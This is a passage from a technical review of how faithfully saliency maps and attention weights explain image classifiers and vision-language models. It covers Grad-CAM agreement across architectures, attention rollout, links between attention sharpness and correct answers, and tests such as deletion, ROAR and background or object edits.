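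They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures, each rated by 25 people according to whether it seemed natural or AI-generated. They had removed another 1,033 pictures, such as illustrations, because many were never meant to look real. The average ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.67, which limits how well any model can predict them. The highest correlation to be expected is

$$\sqrt{0.67} \approx 0.82$$

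The researchers kept the weights of six existing networks fixed. They attached a small network to each and trained it to predict the ratings from the existing network's features. They trained each small network ten times, with different random starting weights and a different split of the pictures into training and test sets each time.

They also had to deal with a confounding factor. People had rated the pictures for quality as well, and the quality ratings correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.84. A model could therefore predict authenticity fairly well just by detecting blur and other defects. The table gives each model's correlation with the authenticity ratings, what remains of it after statistically removing quality, and the average correlation between the Grad-CAM maps of its ten versions:

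| | Authenticity ratings | Quality removed | Maps of the ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The two best models, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins (a network trained without labels), reached 76–77% of the ceiling, which the paper rounds to about 80%. The others reached 61–68%. The two VGG networks predicted almost nothing about authenticity beyond what quality already predicts, so their maps probably show little about what makes a picture look authentic.

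Maps from the ten versions of a model were mostly very similar. They were less similar when the researchers compared only the brightest 5% of each map. For DenseNet161, the area that two versions both marked was on average 41% of the area that at least one of them marked, compared with 81% for VGG16.

Maps from different architectures agreed much less. With Grad-CAM, the correlations were typically moderate, and the VGG maps differed from the rest. The researchers also made maps by covering squares of different sizes in the image and recording how the prediction changed. The average correlations between architectures were then close to zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. A third method, LIME, hides irregular patches of the image and fits a weighted sum to the model's responses. It also gave low correlations, but the weighted sum fit the responses only moderately well.

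Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. The masking maps are very detailed, so small shifts in position can lower their correlation. On some pictures, the models' masking maps correlated above 0.5. For the Grad-CAM maps, the researchers first removed feature maps from each model to reduce its error on the same pictures they wanted to explain, so these maps describe a trimmed version of the model. The researchers also didn't run randomisation checks on their own maps.

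Maps were stable within each architecture, but only the small addition was new each time, and retraining a whole network may change its maps much more. *Signal or noise?* studied models that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Maps from accurate models that differed only in their random starting point had an average correlation of 0.52.

Different maps can still all be faithful. Suppose people judge a picture's authenticity only by the hands in it. One model also relies on the hands but measures their faults imperfectly, so its predictions correlate with people's ratings at 0.8. Another model uses only garbled lettering on signs. If image generators that draw bad hands also tend to garble letters, its predictions could correlate with the ratings at 0.8 too. A faithful map would mark the hands for the first model and the signs for the second.

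A researcher with only these scores and maps could not tell which cue people use. It might be the hands, the lettering, both, or something that tends to accompany them, such as unnaturally smooth skin. To find out, the researcher would need to repair only the hands and ask people to rate the picture again. This experiment would be needed even if the maps were perfectly faithful, because they describe the models, not the people.

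Agreement between models' maps also doesn't show that the models rely on the cue humans use, since several models can learn the same substitute for it. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's masking test, the two architectures whose maps agreed best were VGG16 and VGG19, which had both relied on quality. Their agreement is also unsurprising because their designs are nearly identical.

Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained models gave a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, higher than any single architecture achieved. This suggests that the architectures use partly different information. The researchers could make a masking map for the combined model, but each picture took several hours and the map would still need checking against people's behaviour.

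### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

In medicine, a doctor may use a saliency map to find the disease, so the map may have to do more than describe the model. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested how well maps locate abnormalities by comparing maps from seven saliency methods, applied to several CNN architectures, with outlines drawn by radiologists. Other radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark.

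All seven methods were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating the abnormalities. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, and it fell furthest below the human benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. Its maps matched the outlines better when the model was more confident.

These results can't show whether a low score is due to the model or to the saliency method. If a model recognises a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map would mark the tube and get a low score. Another model might rely on exactly the region that the radiologist outlined and still get a low score, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurred that region into the surrounding tissue. The study is a good reason not to treat such maps as outlines of disease, but it doesn't show how often the models relied on something else.

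### Human gaze as a map of an object detector

An object detector finds all the objects of certain kinds in a picture and draws a box around each. *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, surprisingly, human attention maps were more faithful for detectors than maps computed from the models themselves.

In the preprint *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two detectors, YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on images of traffic. They then recorded the eye movements of people searching two sets of 160 traffic images for cars, trucks and buses, with 49 participants for one set and 27 for the other. To measure a saliency map's faithfulness, they removed or restored the parts of an image that the map marked and recorded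 how the detector's performance changed.

A map of human gaze, though made without the model, can describe the model better than a map computed from its internal values. People searching for cars look at cars, and a detector that works well probably depends mostly on the cars too, so human gaze is a good guess about which parts of the image the detector needs. The detectors' own maps were very noisy, and the averaging step in ordinary Grad-CAM loses information about where each object is. The researchers' improved version, FullGrad-CAM, keeps the gradient at each position and multiplies it by the feature map there.

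The human maps would be the same for any detector, so if one of the detectors had relied on the shadows under the cars, they would not have shown it. The result still shows that a mismatch between a detector's map and human gaze can come from the map rather than the detector. The choice of layer also matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data*, drew FullGrad-CAM maps from many layers of YOLO-v5s. The maps' average correlation with the gaze of people searching for objects was 0.30 for the earlier part of the network and 0.36 for the later part, although the detector's answers were the same.

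Liu and colleagues then used gaze data to improve the maps. Their method, HAG-XAI, learns to combine and smooth the model's feature maps and gradients so that the result matches human attention maps as closely as possible. The new maps were more plausible for both the detectors and image classifiers. They were also more faithful for the detectors, but less faithful for the classifiers, where users still trusted them more.

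## Do attention weights show what the model relied on?

Attention weights show where a transformer collects information at each step, but not which information its answer depends on. In vision-language models, attention often falls on the right part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. How widely the attention is spread has had almost no relation to whether the answer is right.

### From weights to explanations

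Attention maps are appealing as explanations because the model uses attention weights to compute its answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this argument for ViTs, where the weights control how information moves from the patches to the class token.

Each patch contributes its weight times its value to an attention head's output. Suppose a head gives a cow patch a weight of 0.9 and a grass patch a weight of 0.1, but the value is 0.1 for the cow and 5 for the grass. The cow then contributes 0.09 and the grass 0.5, so a map of the weights would highlight the cow even though the grass contributed more.

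The map also depends on which heads and layers the researcher chooses. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images in which people had outlined the evidence for answering a question, and calculated how often a patch inside the outline received more attention than a patch outside it. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the first half of the layers scored 51%, close to chance. All the layers together scored 57%, and the layers that had done best on a set of labelled examples scored 79%.

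The layers also mix information between positions, so after the first layer the entry at the cow's position contains information from other patches, and a large weight on that entry in layer 20 may retrieve information about the grass. Attention maps also leave out the feed-forward network that transforms each entry separately after each attention step.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, the method behind the maps of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, to deal with the mixing. Besides averaging over heads and multiplying the layers' tables, rollout allows for the residual connection, which adds each entry's previous content to what attention has just collected. It assumes that the two contribute equally. With $W$ for a layer's averaged weights and $I$ for the table in which every entry draws only on itself,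 the calculation is

$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

The class token's row of $R$ gives one number per patch.

Take a model with two layers and three entries: the class token, a cow patch and a grass patch, in that order. In layer 1, the class token and the grass patch attend only to themselves, while the cow patch attends only to the grass. With the residual connection, the table is

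$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the class token gives the cow a weight of 0.8 and the grass a weight of 0.2. The residual connection turns its row into $(0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.1)$. Multiplying this row by the first table gives

$$0.5\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 0.5, 0.5) + 0.1\,(0, 0, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.3)$$

In the last layer, the attention weight is 0.8 on the cow and 0.2 on the grass. Rollout instead gives the grass 0.3 and the cow 0.2, because half of what the cow's position held after layer 1 had come from the grass.

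This result depends on the assumption of equal halves. If the values that layer 1 collected were small, attention might make up only a tenth of the cow's new entry. The cow's row would then be $(0,\ 0.9,\ 0.1)$, giving 0.36 for the cow and 0.14 for the grass. Rollout ignores the values, so it gives 0.2 for the cow and 0.3 for the grass in both cases. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing propagation through attention, not how the model's internal states change.

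Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a small language model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores at three of the six layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
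|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Rollout was clearly better than raw attention in the final layer. The improvement was much smaller on a larger pretrained model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For that model, the researchers compared the scores with gradients instead of deleting words, and the final-layer correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Gradients are an imperfect standard, so the low correlations may not be entirely due to the attention scores.

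Rollout has two further limits. It doesn't depend on the answer being explained, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has the same map for "cat" as for "dog". It is harder to apply to models that generate text, where each entry can draw only on earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias the map towards the start of the sequence. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a model that generates text about images, the maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches. A patch's position in the sequence can therefore affect the map regardless of what the patch shows.

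### The debate over language models

Rollout followed a dispute about whether attention explains anything. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word. For many texts, they also found very different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction.

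In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time while leaving the rest of the model alone, although a model learns its attention weights together with everything else. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation.

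Very different weights can give the same prediction. If two entries contain the same information, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce exactly the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, even though the map would highlight a different entry in each case. Mixing makes such duplicates more likely in later layers, where many entries carry similar information. In Abnar and Zuidema's model, the raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

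### Bright patches in the background

Attention maps from vision transformers often contain a few very bright patches in plain areas such as sky or a blank wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that the internal states at these positions were unusually large and contained little information about the patch itself but a lot about the whole image. The models had apparently learned to use uninformative patches to store global information. A bright patch of sky on the map may therefore correctly show where the model collected information, even though that information had little to do with the sky.

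To fix this, they added a few extra entries, called registers, to the sequence. These don't correspond to any part of the picture. In models trained with registers, the bright background patches largely disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later achieved a similar effect without retraining, by moving the large activations of an already trained model into an extra entry. Both methods make the map cleaner but not more complete, because the global information now passes through entries that a map of the patches doesn't show.

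For models without registers, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, correct the map by division. They compute the attention $A$ to each patch of an image $x$ once for the actual question $q$ and once for a general instruction $q'$ to describe the image:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x, q) = \frac{A(x, q)}{A(x, q')}$$

A storage patch with a weight of 0.08 for both the question and the general description has a relative attention of 1. A street sign whose weight rises from 0.005 for the description to 0.02 for a question about the sign has a relative attention of 4, although its raw weight is smaller. The correction can also hide relevant evidence. If a picture shows little besides a dog, the dog may receive much of the attention for the general description too, so its relative attention would stay close to 1 for a question about the dog.

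Liu and colleagues suggest a different cause for the stray patches in their maps, which is that these patches share textures or edges with the real evidence. To clean the maps, they replaced any patch more than ten times as bright as its brightest neighbour with the average of its neighbours. They then used the maps to darken the less attended parts of an image before asking the question again. Without the cleaning step, accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower.

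### Sharp attention and correct answers

A map with one tight spot on the relevant object looks more trustworthy than a diffuse one. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether sharp attention predicts correct answers. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. In each layer, they averaged the attention from the words of the answer to the image patches and scaled the result to sum to one. With $m_s$ for the share of patch $s$, the entropy of the map is

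$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

Low entropy means sharp attention. With natural logarithms, a map that gives four patches equal weight has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives a single patch 97% and the other three 1% each has an entropy of 0.17. The researchers also counted how many separate bright areas each map had beyond the first.

Over 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy and 0.001 with the number of additional bright areas. The 95% confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero, so any linear relation must be very weak. A classifier trained on labelled answers with 11 features of the attention maps was 52–55% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

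Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features but doesn't indicate whether the model will interpret them correctly. They report no comparison with masking a random 30% of the patches, which would probably also have lowered accuracy. The drops therefore show that the masked patches mattered, but not that they mattered more than other patches.

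For POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, they compared several ways to predict whether an answer is correct. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each, where guessing again gives 0.5:

| | LLaVA | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
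| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

For LLaVA, the researchers also trained a network on the full attention maps of all 32 layers, and it reached 0.725. The maps therefore contain some information about correctness that the sharpness measures miss, though much less than the best hidden state (the list of numbers one layer passes to the next), which reached 0.956. This contrast comes from one model on one benchmark. PaliGemma's best hidden state reached only 0.738, and a linear probe on LLaVA's final layer reached 0.620, less than the network trained on attention maps.

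None of these scores measures which parts of the image an answer depends on. A model could rely entirely on a dog's collar and still misread it, and an attention map highlighting the collar would then be faithful even though the answer was wrong. Likewise, a probe that predicts errors well doesn't show which patches the model used. The study is strong evidence against treating sharp attention as a sign of a correct answer, but only indirect evidence about whether attention maps are faithful.

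Individual examples help explain why the correlation is so low. In about 15% of the LLaVA errors that Mann and colleagues examined, attention formed a single tight spot on the relevant object. In one case, attention fell only on a chair, but the model answered "no" when asked whether there was a chair. PaliGemma's attention was sharply focused on a dog, but it wrongly answered that the dog wasn't wearing a collar. In about 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered. Most of these questions were about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, so scattered attention makes sense. The percentages are rough, since the researchers describe the sample as 100 failures and don't explain where the correct answers came from.

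### Sharpness and location

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, seem to report the opposite result. They took 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to POPE questions and linked two patches whenever the attention weight from one to the other was at least 0.1. On average, 13.1% of the links touched the object in question when the answer was correct, compared with 4.2% when it was wrong.

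This is compatible with the near-zero correlations that Mann and colleagues found, because entropy doesn't depend on location. If the object occupies the first of four patches, the attention maps (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) have the same entropy, but only the first marks the object. The location of attention could therefore predict correctness even if its sharpness does not.

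However, the 13.1% and 4.2% are weak evidence that it does. The links run between patches, not from the answer to the patches. In the models that Xi and colleagues describe, the image comes before the question and each entry can use information only from earlier entries, so the links would be the same whatever the question was. They may reflect how thoroughly the model processed the object, but they can't show that the question directed the model's attention to it.

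Object size may also explain part of the difference. Small objects are harder to recognise, and they cover fewer patches, so fewer links touch them by chance. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are not in the picture and therefore have no links. If such questions were more common among the wrong answers, that alone would lower the average.

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, test more directly whether attention falls in the right place. Their benchmark has visual puzzles, such as mentally rotating a shape or folding a sheet of paper, with the possible answers drawn in the image. For 200 puzzles, they measured how much attention fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. The amount of attention correlated with correctness at 0.34, or at 0.41 with the relative attention of Zhang and colleagues. The correct option received more attention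 than the others when the model was right (0.24 compared with 0.16), but almost the same amount when it was wrong (0.18 compared with 0.17).

When the models chose a wrong option, it received no more attention than the correct one. This is evidence against the possibility that the correlation arises simply because a model attends to whichever option it is about to choose. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models locate the relevant information but can't reason about it reliably. But attention did not favour the correct option on the puzzles that the models got wrong, which weakens this conclusion. In some tasks, where a model attends thus seems to predict whether it answers correctly, though even a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

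Xi and colleagues also replaced the attention scores in some heads and layers with random noise. When they did this to 30% of the heads in each of layers 1 to 27 of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.5% on POPE and from 74.3% to 74.8% on VMCBench, which combines questions from 20 other datasets. The models were about equally accurate without the patterns that a map of these heads would show, even though such a map may look convincing.

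The effect of the noise depended heavily on which heads and layers received it. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, noise in 30% of the heads in the last seven layers slightly improved accuracy on VMCBench, but noise in all the heads of those layers reduced it from 67% to 30%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise in some early layers reduced accuracy from 49% to 36%. The researchers picked the heads and layers by testing many combinations on this same benchmark, which favours combinations where noise does little harm. Their results show that many attention patterns are redundant, but not that attention as a whole is. The results are also consistent with the masking experiment of Mann and colleagues, because masking removes what the patches contain, while noise only changes the proportions in which some heads mix that content.

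### The right region and the wrong answer

A model may attend to the right region and still fail because it can't make out the details. Zhang and colleagues studied questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a sign. They added up the relative attention inside the box around the answer and divided it by the average for all boxes of the same size, which removes the advantage of large objects. In the four open models they tested, the ratio was well above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. In one example, a model found the word "moma" but read it as "ama".

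They then gave the models an enlarged crop of the correct region along with the original picture. The table shows accuracy without and with the crop, for text that took up less than 0.5% of the picture and for text that took up at least 5%:

| | Small text | Large text |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1%, 55.8% | 36.3%, 45.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8%, 69.6% | 45.3%, 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4%, 70.0% | 50.7%, 57.0% |
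| Qwen-VL | 56.4%, 70.4% | 68.6%, 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8%, 75.6% | 69.2%, 71.7% |

The crop helped much more with small text than with large text, so the main problem was probably a lack of detail. If the crop had helped mainly by pointing to the right place, it should have helped with large text too.

In other cases, the information reaches the model's internal states but the answer doesn't reflect it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each image patch, they converted the internal state into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. For a red traffic light, for example, they checked whether "red" ranked above other colour names at the patches showing the light. A probe then used these rankings from all layers to determine whether the correct attribute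 was present.

The probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, the researchers also ran them on pictures with noise added to the object to estimate how often they fail to detect that evidence is absent or weak. This gave lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which hold if the probes behave on the noisy pictures as the researchers assume. A probe may also extract information that later layers of the model cannot use, so encoded evidence doesn't necessarily mean the model could easily have answered correctly.

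In the same study, attention from the word for an object separated the patches showing that object from the rest almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen, where guessing scores 0.5. Attention from the word for an attribute was much less useful for deciding whether the object had that attribute, such as whether a traffic light was red. It scored between 0.69 and 0.83, depending on the model and the kind of attribute, while the word rankings scored between 0.87 and 0.97.

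Veikherman and colleagues then increased the attention from the text to the correct object in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found the evidence and 12% of the others. Attention to the correct region therefore has some effect on the answer, but about three quarters of the errors with encoded evidence remained.

In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in four newer models that read pages of text as images. The words containing the evidence received nearly as much attention when the answer was wrong as when it was right. When the researchers enlarged those words by half and repeated 1,000 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%, with 21.9% of all answers changing from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong. They interpret the original errors as failures to use evidence that the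 model had already located. But larger print is also easier to read, so some of those errors may have been failures of perception like those in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

These results may differ from those of Sinha and colleagues because the tasks are difficult for different reasons. A question about a sign more or less specifies where to look, and the hard part is reading the sign. When a puzzle has several similar-looking options, the hard part is finding the right one. Attention to the right place should therefore predict success better in the puzzles than in the sign questions, as the studies found.

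### Larger models

Most of these measurements come from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Mann and colleagues caution that attention may be more closely tied to correctness in larger models or models with different training. Some of the findings do extend to a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Liu and colleagues found their pattern of evidence-focused late layers in this model. When Xi and colleagues put noise into all the heads of its layers 1 to 27, it still answered 79.1% of the VMCBench questions correctly, compared with 82.9% for the best selection of heads.

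The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers cannot read their attention weights. Zhang and colleagues could include GPT-4o only in their cropping experiment, where it gained 10 percentage points on small text, compared with 44 for BLIP-2. This suggests that such failures become less common as models improve, so the correlations and accuracy losses measured in small models may not hold for today's best ones. The design of transformers is still a reason for caution at any size, because the answer also depends on mixing between tokens, value vectors and feed-forward layers.

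A map of attention from the answer to the image patches also leaves out any reasoning steps the model took before answering. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, trained models with up to 235 billion parameters to produce a series of hidden states, called latent tokens, between the question and the answer. In one test, they replaced the eight latent tokens that received the most attention from the answer and left everything else unchanged. The probability of the correct answer fell by 4 percentage points in a model with the usual training and by 11 in one trained to preserve visual evidence in these tokens. The answer therefore depends partly on information that earlier steps collected from the image.

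## How can one test which image evidence a model relies on?

The direct way is to change the evidence and measure how the model's output changes. This doesn't require a saliency map, so the result can be used to judge whether a saliency map is accurate. The simplest interventions blank out pixels. More demanding ones replace a single cue in an otherwise normal picture or alter the model's internal state. The main difficulty is changing only one thing at a time.

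### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that are still widely used. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance on a saliency map and records how the model's score for its original answer falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order. The area under the resulting curve summarises each test. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

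The toy model that relies on grass, with the score $10\,\min(g, 0.5) + 0.1\,c$, can serve as an example. Suppose the cow and the grass each fill half of the picture, and we remove a quarter of the picture at a time:

| Share of the picture removed | Map that ranks the grass first | Map that ranks the cow first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 25% | 5.10 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 5.00 |
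| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 1.95 | 4.40 |

The deletion test correctly ranks the grass-first map above the cow-first map, although a comparison with people's clicks would reverse that order. The insertion test gives the same ranking as deletion, with areas of 4.40 for the grass-first map and 1.95 for the cow-first map.

The two tests can also disagree, because deletion measures whether the marked evidence is necessary and insertion measures whether it is sufficient. For example, one map might mark only the left half of the grass and another only the left half of the cow. In the insertion test, half of the grass gives a score of 5.0 and half of the cow gives 0.05, so the first map looks much better. In the deletion test, removing half of the grass changes nothing, because the other half is enough, while removing half of the cow lowers the score by 0.05, so the second map looks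 slightly better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures of faithfulness can reverse each other's rankings in this way. They conclude that anyone who chooses a measure must justify it by the purpose of the explanation.

A VLM answers in words, so it has no single class score to track. *Saliency-R1* (2026) instead uses the average log-probability that the model assigns to its own original answer, scaled between its values for a blank image and the full image.

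### The effect of the mask itself

Blacking out part of a photograph makes it unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the model's score may come from the lost evidence or from the black patch itself. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a mask can also add false evidence. For example, an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon. They therefore started the insertion test from a blurred picture, but they kept plain patches for the deletion test because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

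*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much the mask matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. One version of the deletion test painted patches black, and another excluded them from the transformer's attention calculation, so that the model computed its answer without them. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black patches | Patches excluded from attention |
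|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the maps did about as well as a random order, probably because the black patches disrupted the model wherever they were. When the researchers excluded patches from attention instead, all three maps clearly beat the random order. These results come from one model with an accuracy of only 57%, and the exclusion method works only in transformers. Researchers still use the older masks. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores for a new map method but calls such tests imperfect, since the model has never seen masked images like these.

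### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answered the objection by testing a network that had seen masked images in training. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method, replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, this suggests that the removed pixels carried useful information.

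Removing 90% of the pixels of ImageNet pictures at random cut the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the original network's drop in accuracy was a poor measure of what the removed pixels had contributed.

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random at choosing which pixels to remove, and were often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute gradient maps for several noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps and VarGrad takes their variance.

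ROAR has its own weakness, because the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a map correctly shows that a network recognises cows by the grass. ROAR would blank out the grass in every picture, and the new network would learn to recognise the cow's body. Its accuracy might hardly fall, so a correct map could get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ and that accuracy may not drop until every redundant cue is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. The new network might also learn from the blanks themselves, since a bird-shaped blank is a good clue that the picture showed a bird.

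Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided both problems by training the model on incomplete pictures from the start. They created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Some training pictures lacked parts, and the researchers counted every species that matched the remaining parts as a valid answer. They could then remove one part at a time from a test picture, measure how much the score changed, and compare the resulting ranking of the parts with the ranking on a map. Pictures with missing parts were already familiar to the model, so it did not need retraining.

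"FunnyBirds: A Synthetic Vision Dataset for a Part-Based Analysis of Explainable AI Methods" tests 24 combinations of models and explanation methods on computer-generated images of birds. The methods tended to find the important areas, but all of them were weak at ranking how much each part mattered. Some of this weakness may come from the standard used to judge them, which measures a part's importance by how much the model's output changes when that part is removed. Removing one part may change little if another part is enough to identify the species. The images are also much simpler than real photographs, so a method's score on them may not carry over to photographs.

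### Replacing the background

Instead of blanking out part of a picture, researchers can replace it with something equally realistic. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same category or of a random one. The table compares two networks with the same ResNet-50 design:

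| Accuracy on the nine categories | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained only on the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| New background from the same category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| New background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the two new backgrounds | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks were equally accurate on the original pictures, but a misleading background lowered the second network's accuracy more than twice as much as the first's. The middle row shows the effect of cutting and pasting alone, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. This lowered the first network's accuracy by 13.9 points and the second's by 6.4. Without this control, the losses would have been 19.9 and 20.7 points, and the two networks would have seemed to rely on the background about equally.

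Across all the networks tested, the difference was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine categories. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network predict the background's category instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because they searched many backgrounds for one that worked. They also estimate that one classifier needed the background to recognise about 35% of the pictures, but this is probably too high because it doesn't correct for the effects of cutting and pasting.

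*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) adds controls with objects alone on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, to separate the object's contribution from that of its surroundings.

### Editing a single cue for a vision-language model

With image editors, researchers can now change a single object and leave the rest of the scene in place. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses such edits to measure how much a VLM relies on a cue:

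$$R = P(\text{error after a misleading edit}) - P(\text{error after a control edit})$$

To test reliance on the scene, the researchers erase an object but keep the things that usually accompany it, then ask the model whether the object is there. For example, they might erase a keyboard from a desk and leave the mouse and monitor. As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. If the model wrongly reports a keyboard in 30% of such pictures and the unrelated object in 5%, its reliance on the scene is 25 percentage points. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so the editing itself explains little of the effect.

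*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes a familiar number, such as how many legs an animal has. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it repeated its original answer after the edit. Its correct answers therefore showed little about whether it had counted the legs, since it could have known the usual number without looking, although a map that highlighted the legs would have suggested that it had counted them.

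Clean edits are hard to make. According to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), many generated pictures were too ambiguous or poor in quality to use, and image generators seem to favour familiar attributes and arrangements, so an editor asked to add a fifth leg to a dog may draw only four. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) allows only edits that change one object or one attribute and make a different answer clearly true. Its editor succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts (86.6%). If most of the failures involve difficult scenes, the remaining pictures are not a representative sample.

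### Planting a cue

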